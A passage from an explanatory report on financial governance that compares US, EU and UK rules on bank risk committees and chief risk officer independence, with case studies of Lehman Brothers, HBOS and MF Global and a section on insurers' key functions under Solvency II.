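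Directors can learn useful things from serving on other boards, but Kress thinks banks benefit less from this than most companies do. One study he cites found that directors' outside seats improved a company's controls only when those seats were in related industries. American law bars directors of a large banking group from joining the board of another, so most of their other seats are in unrelated businesses.

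The evidence from banks mostly supports Kress. In a study of 147 large bank holding companies in 2006, Elizabeth Cooper and Hatice Uzun found that one extra board seat per director was associated with up to 8.4% more risk, as measured by share returns. But Elyas Elyasiani and Ling Zhang found that, among 116 bank holding companies between 2001 and 2010, those with busier directors performed better and had less risk. Kress discounts this result because the sample left out the six largest groups and the apparent benefit shrank during the crisis. However, most banks that must have a risk committee are much smaller than those six. The correlations in both studies could also arise because certain kinds of bank attract busy directors.

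Kress contrasts JPMorgan with PNC, a Pittsburgh bank that came through the 2008 crisis well. The chairs of PNC's risk and audit committees were retired and sat on no other public company boards. When PNC was about to buy National City, a troubled bank, the risk committee's chair pointedly asked the chief executive why he wanted to do this during a severe recession. PNC bought National City anyway, and the purchase turned out well. The chair clearly had time to question the deal, but the story is weak evidence that his attention made the bank safer, partly because Kress chose his cases knowing how they had ended.

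In the EU, a director of a significant bank may hold at most four board seats, and a full-time executive may hold at most two besides the executive post. Kress proposed limiting directors of large American banking groups to three public company boards. Under the proposal, the lead independent director and the chairs of the risk and audit committees at the biggest institutions could sit on only one other board and could not be serving executives of public companies. Regulation YY still sets no limit on board seats.

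*Overstretched and overcommitted*, a reply from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), defends the benefits of serving on several boards but accepts that large financial institutions need directors with fewer commitments. Others doubt that counting seats is the best way to judge workload. *Are corporate board members too busy to do their jobs well*, from the Journal of Management Studies, reports better results when directors serve on a wider mix of committees, and stresses that some board roles are much more demanding than others.

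### Finding qualified people

A limit on board seats could make it harder to find experts. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) uses data on the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. The median bank had seven outside directors, only one of whom had been a manager or executive at a bank. In 2020 the average share of outside directors with such experience was 17% at American banks and 24% elsewhere, even though commentators had been calling for more expertise since the crisis. They called for it again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

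The country where a bank was based explained 64% of the variation in board independence in 2006 and 48% in 2019, but less than 10% of the variation in banking experience. Ferreira and colleagues think regulation is the most likely reason, since governments have pushed much harder for independent directors than for experienced ones. Most of the banks in the sample were probably too small for Regulation YY's expertise rule to apply. The measure of banking experience also leaves out people whose experience came from insurers or securities firms, some of whom could meet that rule.

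Directors with banking experience also sat on more boards than others, which suggests that they are scarce. If so, limiting how many boards a director can sit on would make it harder for banks to meet an expertise requirement. A bank's former employees are an obvious source of experience, but they cannot chair its risk committee until three years after they leave.

Kress addressed the shortage in his *Comment letter on "Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectations for Boards of Directors"* (2018), arguing that the strictest limits would apply to only about 30 directors and that banks could pay them more to make up for the other seats they gave up. In 2017, average pay for outside directors already ranged from $275,000 to more than $600,000 at the eight American banking groups that international regulators class as globally systemically important. Banks can also recruit directors from outside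 banking. In 2012, the risk committee of Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, included Jewell Hoover, who had spent 28 years at the OCC.

Some people think most members do not need to be experts. Bert Otto, an OCC official, told Bank Director that committees need curious people who "keep asking 'Why?'" and understand the basics of risk management. Christina Speh, a consultant, said members can leave the expert work to the CRO. That is reasonable for most members, but only if the CRO knows where the dangers are and is willing to report them.

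## What makes a chief risk officer independent

A CRO who finds a danger may have to report it to the person who created it. Often that person is the chief executive, who may also decide whether the CRO gets a bonus, hears about the next acquisition or keeps the job. A CRO's independence depends on

- whom the CRO reports to, and whether anyone can block or edit the reports;
- who appoints, pays and can remove the CRO;
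- whether the CRO has any part in earning profits from the risks the bank takes;
- whether the CRO can get the information needed to judge those risks; and
- whether the CRO can stop a transaction or only warn about it.

A CRO can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, a CRO whom only the board can dismiss is of little use if traders can hide their positions.

### Reporting lines

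The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires the CRO to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, an arrangement known as dual reporting. A bank would break this rule if its CRO could reach the committee only through the finance director.

Under the current international principles, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), the CRO should also be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executive directors present. Otherwise, a CRO might have to criticize the chief executive's plans in front of the chief executive.

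The OCC places the head of risk one level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board and its committees. It also expects the risk unit to tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which the unit and the chief executive disagree about a risk, or in which the chief executive ignores the bank's risk framework or lets others ignore it. This duty is stronger than a right to speak because the CRO doesn't have to decide whether a disagreement is worth a fight and can tell the chief executive that reporting it is mandatory.

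This provision may soon stop applying to most banks now covered by the OCC's standards. The OCC has proposed raising the asset threshold to $700 billion (Federal Register, 2025), and it cites the instructions on when to alert the chief executive and the board as an example of excessive detail. A bank with $300 billion in assets would still be covered by Regulation YY, but that rule's reporting duties do not mention disagreements with the chief executive.

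### Appointment, pay and removal

Regulation YY requires a company to appoint a CRO who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The company must also make sure that the CRO's pay and other incentives are consistent with giving an objective assessment of the company's risks. A bonus tied to this year's trading profits would probably violate this requirement, because the CRO would lose money by objecting to a profitable trade.

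The CRO provisions in the eCFR contain no rules on removal. They do not require directors to approve a CRO's appointment, pay or dismissal, or the company to explain a dismissal to the Federal Reserve. Unless the bank's own charter or policies gave directors a say, a chief executive could dismiss a troublesome CRO and comply by appointing another qualified person. The provisions also set no deadline for filling a vacancy. Silicon Valley Bank went about eight months without a CRO in the year before it failed.

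Other rules protect the CRO better. Under the OCC's standards, the board or its risk committee must approve the head of risk's appointment, removal and annual pay. Article 76(5) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires a bank to get approval from the board in its supervisory role, which in practice means the non-executive directors, before removing its head of risk.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants directors to approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and "other changes" to the position, as well as the CRO's performance review, pay and budget. If a bank removes its CRO, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The public would learn only that the CRO had left, and the bank could word the announcement to obscure a dismissal. But a chief executive might hesitate to dismiss a CRO for objecting to a deal if a supervisor were going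 to ask why, and perhaps question the CRO too.

Approval by directors has a limit, since they may simply trust the chief executive's account. A chief executive can also make the job impossible without dismissing the CRO, by cutting the budget or excluding the CRO from important meetings. The Basel provisions on the budget and on changes to the position therefore matter.

### Separation from profit-making

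A risk officer who helps to earn a profit has a reason to judge the risks behind it favourably. Article 76(5) of the directive therefore requires a risk function that is independent of the bank's operations. The Basel principles bar the CRO from managing, or having financial responsibility for, a business that earns revenue. They also discourage "dual hatting", in which the finance chief or another senior manager doubles as CRO, but accept that small banks may have no alternative.

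Large banks also place risk officers inside individual businesses, where the same problem arises. JPMorgan's London investment operation had its own CRO and risk staff at the time of its 2012 loss, as Bank Director noted. Risk officers in Wells Fargo's businesses long answered mainly to the heads of those businesses. Under the OCC's standards, no executive of a front line unit may oversee a risk unit. The definition of a front line unit covers many that cut costs or provide technology, as well as those that bring in revenue.

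Complete separation would have drawbacks, because people who have never made a loan may not see how a borrower can mislead a lender. The Basel Committee notes that some banks rotate staff between business and risk jobs, which helps each group understand the other and can raise the standing of risk work. It warns that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run.

### Information, and the power to stop a deal

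Under the Basel principles, the CRO should have access to all necessary information, and the risk unit to every business and subsidiary that could create a serious risk. Regulation YY instead requires the bank to have systems for identifying and reporting risks. The difference could matter when one of the bank's businesses wants to keep a plan secret until it has signed the contract.

A CRO who knows about a deal may still be unable to stop it. Suppose a bank's credit committee, which approves large loans, is considering lending $500 million to a property developer. The CRO could have

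- the power to warn, by telling the committee or the directors that the loan is too risky;
- a veto, which blocks the loan but cannot make the bank grant it; or
- the power to approve, with a vote for or against the loan.

The power to approve can weaken a CRO's independence, although it sounds like the strongest power. If the CRO votes for the loan and the developer gets into trouble a year later, the CRO must tell the board that a loan he or she supported has gone bad. The Basel Committee reports that, for this reason, some banks prefer to give the CRO only a veto. A veto does not remove the problem entirely, since colleagues may treat a CRO's silence as consent.

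In EBA (2022), the European Banking Authority answers a question about a harder case, in which the CRO chaired the credit committee and was personally liable for its lending decisions, with no procedure for referring them to the chief executive. The questioner worried that this made the CRO responsible for business decisions. The answer starts from Article 76(5), which requires the risk function to be independent of operations but also "actively involved" in all material risk management decisions. A bank cannot fully meet both requirements either by keeping the CRO away from lending or by putting the CRO in charge of it.

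Regulation YY makes the CRO responsible for promptly resolving weaknesses in risk management, but it gives the CRO no veto and no authority over the businesses where those weaknesses occur. A CRO who wants to shrink a trading desk may still need the chief executive to order it.

| | Regulation YY | OCC standards | Basel principles | EU, Article 76(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to directors | Reports directly to the risk committee | Unrestricted; must report serious disagreements with the chief executive | Unrestricted, including without executives present | Direct, where necessary |
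| Removal | No provision | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves; bank discloses it and discusses it with the supervisor | Board approves in advance |
| Pay | Consistent with an objective view of risk | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves | Other articles cover pay |
| Separation | Bank must have processes to keep the risk unit independent | No front line executive oversees the risk unit | No revenue role and, in principle, no second executive job | Independent of operations |
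| Power over a deal | Not specified | Not specified | Some banks give a veto only | Right to warn the board |

### Stature

The Basel principles and Article 76(5) both call for "stature", but neither offers a way to measure it. Outsiders can see some signs of it, such as whether the CRO sits on the executive committee and earns about as much as the heads of the main businesses. Other signs are visible only inside the bank, such as whether the chief executive supports the CRO who complains that a star trader has breached a limit.

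A CRO can have every formal right but lack stature. The bank can put the CRO one level below the chief executive and schedule a quarterly report to the committee, then give it ten minutes at the end of a long meeting. Directors can listen to the report and still approve whatever the chief executive wants.

Part of the difficulty is that a CRO often warns about losses that are unlikely in any given year. Suppose a CRO correctly warns that a business has a one-in-twenty chance each year of causing a disastrous loss. The chance of five years without such a loss is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. The CRO will therefore probably look wrong after five years, while the head of the business can point to five years of profits. Each further warning may carry less weight, even though the risk has not changed.

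This gives CROs a reason to be selective about which decisions they challenge, and it makes their standing depend on things that rules can't provide, such as a reputation for good judgment. The Basel principles call for a CRO who can explain risk clearly and discuss it constructively with directors and managers. Directors are less likely to dismiss a CRO as a pessimist if the CRO shows them how much a trade could lose and what would cause the loss.

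### Personal accountability in Britain

Most of these rules place duties on the bank. Britain also places duties on individuals through the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A bank's CRO needs approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers. The bank must give both regulators a statement of the CRO's responsibilities.

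If the bank breaks a rule in that area, either regulator can fine or ban the CRO, but it must first show that the CRO failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

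Personal liability might strengthen a CRO's position. A CRO whose career is at stake can object more forcefully than one who only thinks a decision is unwise, and fear of a later investigation gives them reason to put warnings in writing. But liability might also lead CROs to protect themselves by objecting in writing to everything, with little effort to distinguish the serious dangers. It could also encourage business heads to treat risk as the CRO's problem, which the regime tries to prevent by making business heads accountable for their own areas. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system.

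The regime also requires the bank to make a non-executive director, normally the chair of the risk committee, personally responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. If a chief executive pushed out a CRO for giving unwelcome advice, the regulators would know which director to question. Regulation YY has no equivalent requirement.

In a similar move, the EU's 2024 amendments to the directive require a written statement of role and duties for each board member, senior manager and key function holder. Key function holders include heads of risk. The EBA has consulted on guidelines for how banks should prepare these statements and map who is responsible for what.

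### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

Madelyn Antoncic, an economist who had worked at Goldman Sachs and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was Lehman Brothers' chief risk officer while it expanded into commercial property and loans for company buyouts. She had reservations about how fast it was taking on these risks. She later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that senior executives had been pushing so hard that the wheels started to come off. According to Andrew Ross Sorkin's history of the crisis, *Too Big to Fail*, these executives often asked her to leave the room when the executive committee discussed risk.

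In 2007 Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government policy. Christopher O'Meara, until then the chief financial officer, took over as head of risk. He was the executive who told the board's risk committee in January 2008 about the increase in the risk appetite limit. The bankruptcy examiner found that Lehman eventually exceeded its own limits by 70% in commercial property and by 100% in buyout loans.

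Regulation YY would not have covered Lehman, because the firm was not a bank holding company. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies a week after Lehman failed, so the rule would probably cover a similar firm now. That firm's CRO would report to the risk committee every quarter, whereas Lehman replaced Antoncic during the four months when its committee did not meet.

Regulation YY would not have stopped Lehman from moving her, though it might have led someone to question whether O'Meara's career in finance had given him enough experience of managing risk. The Basel principles would have helped more. They call for the board to approve changes to the CRO's position as well as dismissals, and for the bank to discuss a removal with its supervisor. Lehman's directors might still have approved the move, but someone would have had to give them a reason.

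Lehman's chief risk officer was senior and well qualified, and the bank had formal limits for her to enforce, but she lacked the chief executive's support. No rule on reporting or removal would have kept her in the room with the other executives.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, responsible for checking that it obeyed financial regulations. In February 2009, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast, that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls, and that managers resisted challenge.

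James Crosby, the chief executive of HBOS, dismissed Moore in late 2004. Moore said his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk. Moore brought a legal claim as a whistleblower, which HBOS settled on terms that restricted what he could say. HBOS maintained that it had removed him as part of a reorganization. The accounting firm KPMG investigated his allegations and rejected them, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor. The government had to rescue HBOS in 2008. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, the day after Moore's evidence became public.

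Moore's work concerned regulation and sales practices, while HBOS lost most heavily on corporate loans, especially for property, so the common account that he foresaw the collapse goes a little too far. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found wider weaknesses, which it called "a matter of design, not accident". HBOS's central risk staff had low status beside its operating divisions, and successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk and knew that their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank.

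Current British rules would have made it harder for Crosby to remove Moore on his own if Moore had headed the whole risk function. Britain kept the protection in Article 76(5), so the board would have had to approve the removal, and the director responsible for the function's independence would have had to consider whether it was justified. But Moore ran only one part of risk, and it is not clear that this protection would have covered him. Whistleblowing rules might have helped him more. Since 2016 they have required large banks to appoint a non-executive director as whistleblowers' champion and to state in settlement agreements that staff may still report wrongdoing.

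### Michael Roseman at MF Global

MF Global was an American broker that mainly handled futures trades for customers. Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, became chief executive in March 2010 and began betting the firm's own money on government bonds from European countries such as Italy and Spain. MF Global borrowed against the bonds until they matured. It would profit if the governments repaid their debts, but lenders could demand more cash if the bonds fell in price in the meantime.

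Michael Roseman, the CRO, warned Corzine about this danger as the position grew. In November 2010 he presented his concerns to the board, including what would happen if the firm had to find more cash. He told a congressional hearing in 2012 that others had challenged his scenarios as implausible. The directors raised the limit to more than $4 billion. In January 2011 the firm told Roseman it was replacing him. He believed his views on the bonds were at least part of the reason.

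His successor, Michael Stockman, reported to the chief operating officer, one of Corzine's subordinates. MF Global's position reached about $6.3 billion, and the firm filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011 after customers and lenders lost confidence. It had also improperly used customers' money to meet its cash needs. Corzine was right that the governments would repay the bonds in full, but the firm ran out of cash long before they did.

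Regulation YY would not apply to MF Global even today, because the firm was not a bank and had only about $40 billion in assets. It would instead fall under the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures brokers. Since 2013 the commission has required brokers to have a risk unit that is independent of the business and reports directly to senior management, and to send quarterly risk reports to the board and the commission. The rules do not require the board to approve the removal of the head of risk.

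Roseman's case is the most discouraging for advocates of direct access to the board, because he had that access. He warned the directors about the danger that later destroyed the firm, and they sided with a famous chief executive who knew bond trading far better than they did. If Roseman's removal had required board approval, the same directors would have made that decision. Only a veto would clearly have changed the outcome, and a board that rejected his advice was unlikely to give him one. The copy of each risk report that now goes to the commission may be more useful, because the warning reaches someone whom the chief executive cannot outshine or replace.

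These cases are famous because the firms failed. Nobody records how often a chief executive was right to overrule a CRO's false alarm, or to replace a CRO who was not very good. A rule that made CROs impossible to remove would also protect bad ones.

### The argument over reporting to the chief executive

Regulation YY requires the CRO to report to the chief executive, even though the chief executive may be the person the CRO most needs to restrain. Defenders of dual reporting argue that the chief executive's immediate subordinates learn about acquisitions and new products while there is still time to change them, whereas directors may hear about them weeks later. Accordingly, under the Basel principles, the CRO should take part in decisions about strategy, new products and pay.

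Reporting to the chief executive also gives the CRO influence. Traders who might ignore a committee of part-time directors will promptly obey the chief executive. If the CRO answered only to the board, business heads might treat the risk unit as police and tell it as little as possible.

Critics reply that the chief executive can use the same relationship to control the CRO. A CRO who wants to stay on good terms may soften a warning before it reaches the committee, or settle a disagreement privately and never mention it. Directors cannot easily detect this, because a CRO who has given way looks the same to them as one who has nothing to report. Some statistical studies of the 2008 crisis also support having the CRO report to the board.

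The OCC's requirement to report disagreements partly protects a CRO's independence, as do private meetings with directors. But a CRO who hopes to run one of the bank's businesses someday will care about the chief executive's opinion, as the risk directors at HBOS apparently did. Appointing a CRO who plans to retire after the job would reduce this problem, but a bank could not fill every risk post that way.

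Internal audit offers an alternative model. Under the OCC's standards, the audit committee approves the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay, and the chief executive need not oversee even the auditor's administrative work. Auditors can keep this distance from management because they mostly examine decisions after a bank has made them, but a CRO is supposed to change decisions beforehand and usually has to take part in the discussions to do so.

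The Federal Reserve allows a chief risk officer's second boss to be someone other than the chief executive. The US chief risk officer of a large foreign bank normally reports to the US risk committee and to the bank's global head of risk. This keeps the officer from depending on the head of the US business, but it works only because the bank has a more senior risk officer. At the top of a group, the only alternative to the chief executive is an executive with another job. Stockman's position at MF Global shows the drawback of that arrangement, because he reported to someone who had less power than the chief executive to cut the bond position and no more independence from him.

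## Key function holders in insurance and investment firms

European insurance law requires each insurer to carry out four control tasks, known as key functions, and to make someone responsible for each. These key function holders must pass a test of competence and character, and the insurer must tell its supervisor who they are. The law doesn't require a board risk committee.

The requirements come from Solvency II, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), which has applied since January 2016. They cover nearly all insurers, including many far smaller than the $50 billion banking groups subject to Regulation YY.

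### The four functions

An insurer collects premiums now and may pay the claims decades later, so it can look profitable for years while charging too little. Solvency II therefore adds an actuarial function to the three control functions that banks also have.

- Risk management helps to identify, measure and report risks, including those that the capital rules do not fully capture.
- Compliance advises the board on the law and assesses how legal changes could affect the insurer.
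- Internal audit evaluates the insurer's controls and governance.
- The actuarial function coordinates the calculation of reserves, the money set aside for future claims. It compares past estimates with what happened and gives an opinion on the insurer's policy for accepting risks.

All four functions report to the board. Under Article 268 of a more detailed EU regulation, insurers must keep each function free from influences that could compromise its objectivity. People performing a function may approach any member of staff on their own initiative, and must promptly tell the board about any major problem in their area. The article is reproduced in *Specific provisions*, from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors.

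The directive requires the board to decide how to act on internal auditors' findings and to make sure that those actions are carried out. It places no matching duty on the board when the head of risk gives a warning. These rules would also have allowed MF Global's directors to listen to Michael Roseman and overrule him.

Insurers must also assess their own risks and capital needs regularly, and without delay after a significant change. They must take the results into account in strategic decisions and send them to the supervisor, who may then learn about a danger that the board has played down.

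### Fit and proper

Article 42 of the directive requires key function holders to be "fit" and "proper" at all times. They are fit if their qualifications, knowledge and experience are adequate for sound and prudent management, and proper if they are of good repute and integrity.

The directive sets no minimum experience, and national supervisors expect more experience at larger insurers. EIOPA's *Peer Review of Key Functions* (2018) reported that Belgium's supervisor expected at least five years of relevant experience at significant insurers and three at others. Luxembourg's supervisor normally wanted a trained actuary to head the actuarial function, but could accept a graduate in economics or engineering if the business was simple enough.

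An insurer must notify its supervisor when a key function holder changes and provide the information needed to assess the successor. The directive does not require the supervisor's advance approval, although national law can. It also does not require the board to approve a dismissal, whereas EU law requires this for a bank's head of risk. If an insurer replaced its head of risk for being too cautious, the supervisor would learn about the successor but might not learn the reason for the change.

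An insurer can pay an outside firm to perform a key function, which may give a small company expertise it could not otherwise afford. The insurer remains fully responsible for the work and must notify the supervisor beforehand. Under EIOPA's guidelines, it should also have someone inside the company who knows enough to challenge the outside firm. This can be difficult for captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover its own group's risks. EIOPA found that most captives in Luxembourg had no employees, so a non-executive director might have to take on the role.

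### The 2025 amendments

A directive adopted at the end of 2024 and published in 2025 tightens these rules. It takes effect on 30 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Insurance quarterly legal and regulatory update*. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, insurers will have to appoint a different person to each of the four functions and give the supervisor reasons when they replace a key function holder. An insurer could still describe a dismissal as a reorganization, as HBOS did with Paul Moore, but it would have to give that explanation to the supervisor, who could check it. Every supervisor will have the power to make an insurer remove a key function holder who is not fit and proper.

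Small and simple insurers will be able to combine the risk, compliance and actuarial roles, or give the people in those roles other jobs, if they manage the conflicts of interest. An insurer that sells only non-life policies, such as motor or home insurance, qualifies only if it collects at most €100 million a year in premiums. A life insurer can hold at most €1 billion in reserves. Both must meet further conditions, including limits on investment risk. Larger insurers will need the supervisor's approval before they combine roles.

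The new exception does not cover internal audit. *Article 271 Internal audit function*, in the existing detailed regulation, already bars internal auditors from other work but lets them perform another key function under certain conditions, mainly where separate staff would cost a small insurer too much.

### A head of risk who also runs pricing

Suppose a motor insurer sells 250,000 policies a year. Last year each policy cost it €900 on average in claims and expenses. Its head of risk also runs pricing and sets next year's price at €920, assuming costs will rise by 2%.

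| Rise in costs | Cost per policy | Profit or loss per policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €918 | €2 profit | €0.5 million profit |
| 6% | €954 | €34 loss | €8.5 million loss |

An independent head of risk would ask why the pricing team expected only 2%, and whether the insurer could absorb the loss if that forecast was wrong. Here, the head of risk would have to question their own forecast, perhaps just after a low price had brought in many new customers.

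The actuarial head, whose job includes giving an opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy, might still object. But the same person may also head risk management. EIOPA found insurers that combined the two functions in 28 of 31 countries, more countries than for any other combination it examined.

Solvency II does not currently ban the arrangement outright. The insurer would have to show that the arrangement suits the size and complexity of its business and that it is managing the conflict. The Czech supervisor does not let an actuarial head also run pricing for long, and might well take the same view of a head of risk. Other supervisors have accepted safeguards for similar conflicts. In Lithuania, for example, an outside company checked the work of an actuarial head who also calculated reserves.

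With €230 million in premiums, this insurer will be too large for the small-company exception in 2027. The amended text explicitly requires separation only among the four key functions. But its exception also covers "any other function", which implies that a head of risk who runs pricing needs approval too. The supervisor would normally have two months to decide. If the arrangement was already in place when the amendments entered into force in January 2025, the insurer might be able to keep it for up to four financial years without approval.

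An insurer a quarter of the size would have €57.5 million in premiums and could keep the arrangement without asking permission if it met the other conditions. One is that its claims and expenses have averaged less than its premiums over the past three years. A small insurer that charged too little could therefore lose the exception, but only after it had already made losses.

### Investment firms

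Investment firms trade securities, manage portfolios or advise clients, but do not take deposits. The EU's Investment Firms Directive of 2019 requires some to have a risk committee made up only of non-executive directors, who advise the board on risk appetite and strategy. The largest dealers, generally those with at least €15 billion in assets, follow the rules for banks instead.

Small and non-interconnected firms are exempt from most of the directive's governance rules. To qualify, a firm must, among other things, manage less than €1.2 billion for clients and hold no client money. Larger firms need a risk committee unless their own assets, including off-balance-sheet items, averaged €100 million or less over the previous four years. Member states can raise that limit to €300 million for firms with little trading and few derivatives.

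This measure of size is better suited to dealers that risk their own money than to fund managers. A firm could manage €50 billion for clients and be exempt from the committee requirement, because the clients' investments are not on its balance sheet. It would still have to follow the directive's other governance rules.

Investment firms above the smallest category must also assess their key function holders. These include the heads of control functions and the chief financial officer, according to the draft *Joint ESMA EBA guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026) from the EBA and ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority. European regulators have also set up a system for national supervisors to exchange information about such people. Regulation Tomorrow's *Joint ESAs guidelines on the system for the exchange of information* (2025) describes the guidelines for using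 it. The system should make it harder for someone with a poor record in one country to start afresh in another.

Britain kept a similar committee requirement after leaving the EU, with limits of £100 million and £300 million, but only half of the committee's members, including the chair, must be non-executive.

### Approval before the job starts

Britain goes further than Solvency II by requiring regulators to approve some senior staff before they start. It extended the Senior Managers Regime, which already covered bank risk officers, to insurers in 2018 and to most investment firms in 2019. Insurers need approval for their chief risk officer, chief actuary, and heads of internal audit and compliance. Most investment firms need it for their head of compliance, but only the larger or more complex ones need it for a chief risk officer. In 2025 the Treasury proposed letting regulators drop advance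 approval for some senior roles.

EU banking rules have moved towards the insurance model. Before the sixth Capital Requirements Directive (CRD VI), the European Central Bank's powers over banks' key function holders came from national law, as Clifford Chance's *CRD6 new EU rules for bank senior managers and governance* (2024) explains. CRD VI puts such powers into EU law, and member states had to apply most of it from 11 January 2026. Supervisors must now assess the heads of control functions and the chief financial officer at large banks. Banks also need their non-executive directors' approval to remove the head of compliance or internal audit, as they already did for the head of risk.

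Supervisors can carry out some of these assessments after the person has started work. A&O Shearman's *ESMA and EBA consult on revised suitability assessment guidelines* notes that the draft guidelines also cover applications made in advance in such cases. An early refusal is much easier, because a bank that has to remove its head of risk six months into the job must find a replacement while the risks continue.

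| | Can the supervisor refuse a person? | Can a small firm combine roles? | Must the officer speak up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, Regulation YY | No general power to refuse a CRO | Groups below $50 billion are exempt | CRO must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee |
| EU banks, CRD VI | Supervisor assesses control heads at large banks | Another senior manager can head risk if there is no conflict | Control heads can warn the board directly |
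| EU insurers, Solvency II | Depends on national law; power to order removal everywhere from 2027 | Yes, but from 2027 not with internal audit | Function holders must promptly report major problems to the board |
| UK banks and insurers | Yes, before the person starts | Sometimes, depending on the firm | Senior managers must also tell regulators what they would reasonably expect to know |

Under a separate law, American regulators can block a troubled bank from appointing a senior executive, but by then the bank may already have taken the risks that a better chief risk officer would have opposed.

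The duty to inform regulators is the most important difference for someone in Roseman's position. A British chief risk officer whose board dismisses a serious warning may have to take it to the regulator. Solvency II does not require this of key function holders, though some countries have traditionally been stricter with actuaries. In Germany, a life insurer's responsible actuary must alert the supervisor if the board fails to fix a problem that could prevent the actuary from certifying the reserves.

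### How supervisors apply the rules

For its 2018 review, EIOPA questioned supervisors in 31 European countries about their practices in 2016, the first year of Solvency II. Most supervisors checked key function holders when insurers notified them of an appointment. Supervisors with concerns usually discussed them with the insurer instead of issuing a formal decision, although some had rejected appointees.

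Several supervisors knew little about the insurers they oversaw. Some did not fully know which key function holders also ran parts of the business. Luxembourg's supervisor had assessed the fitness only of actuarial heads. Sixteen supervisors did not oversee the firms to which insurers had outsourced key functions, even though one such firm might serve many insurers and have too little time for each.

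Supervisors also disagreed about whether the head of risk should sit on the board. Belgium's supervisor asked insurers to arrange this, and the Czech one supported it, because it gave the board more knowledge of risk. EIOPA worried that other directors might be less willing to challenge a colleague, and recommended that both supervisors check whether the rest of the board could challenge the head of risk effectively.

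EIOPA recommended improvements to 18 supervisors. By January 2021, 12 had made all of them and six had made some, according to EIOPA's *Follow-up Report on Peer Review of Key Functions* (2021). Supervisors made the least progress on key function holders who worked under another manager, where only one of five supervisors had done everything EIOPA asked. The follow-up relied mainly on supervisors' accounts of their own work, though EIOPA asked 14 of them for more information.

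The International Association of Insurance Supervisors sets global standards, the Insurance Core Principles, which call for the same four functions and suitable people to head them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use these standards to assess how well countries supervise insurers. These assessments can show whether a supervisor has and uses the power to reject an unsuitable head of risk, but not whether this leads insurers to take fewer bad risks.

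Evidence on outcomes is lacking. Neither of EIOPA's reports compared losses or failures at insurers that combined roles with those at insurers that separated them. A simple comparison would mislead, because combined roles are more common at small insurers. Comparing insurers before and after 2016 would not isolate the effect of combining roles, since Solvency II changed their capital requirements at the same time. The 2027 amendments may allow a better test, because non-life insurers just above €100 million in premiums will need approval to combine roles, while similar insurers just below it will not.

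## Whose interests the committee and the risk officer serve

Oversight can mean protecting shareholders from managers, who may hide losses or take reckless risks to earn a bonus. It can also mean protecting the public from shareholders and managers together, when both stand to gain from a risk and outsiders would bear much of the loss.

A good committee often protects shareholders and everyone else at the same time. JPMorgan's London trades were bad for its shareholders, so even directors who cared only about shareholders had good reason to stop them. The two jobs conflict when a risk is a good bet for shareholders but a bad one for everyone else, like the risky loans in the earlier example.

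Independence from managers does not resolve that conflict, because independent directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, just as executive directors do (Omarova, 2017, *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability*). Teaching them more about banking or making them readier to question managers may help them serve shareholders better, but it does not make them serve the public.

A chief risk officer is in a similar position. A CRO who can speak freely gives the committee accurate information, but the committee decides what to do with it. Wishnick adds that risk management is a young profession whose members tend to gain authority by helping a company find safe ways to profit. Its professional bodies do ask members to consider more than profit. The Global Association of Risk Professionals requires its members to obey the law, and the Institute of Risk Management also expects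 its members to respect the law's spirit and be open with regulators. But membership is voluntary, and these duties would not require a CRO to oppose a lawful risk that shareholders would welcome.

### What the Federal Reserve left out

Congress had the Federal Reserve write the committee rules to protect the financial system. Wishnick examined four features of the committee that the Fed could have used for this purpose: its functions, its composition, its members' pay and their personal liability. He concluded that the Fed had mostly not used them that way.

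Regulation YY's provisions on the committee's functions specify what it must approve and which reports it must receive, but rarely give the reasons. They mention the bank's safety and soundness only in connection with liquidity risk at groups with at least $100 billion in assets. For other risks, they do not help a director choose between the interests of shareholders and those of the public.

A bank could still state a public purpose in the committee's charter. Wishnick read these charters at the 16 largest banking groups the Fed regulates, those with at least $250 billion in assets in September 2024. He found that six include criteria related to safety or soundness, while the other ten don't mention the bank's safety or soundness, or financial stability.

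| What the committee's charter covers | Banking groups |
|---|---|
| A general duty concerning the safety and soundness of the group or its banks | JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab, Truist, U.S. Bancorp |
| Safety and soundness, but only when overseeing pay | Morgan Stanley |
| The soundness of the bank's "risk culture" | BMO |
| None of these | Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, PNC, TD, Capital One, Bank of New York Mellon, State Street, American Express |

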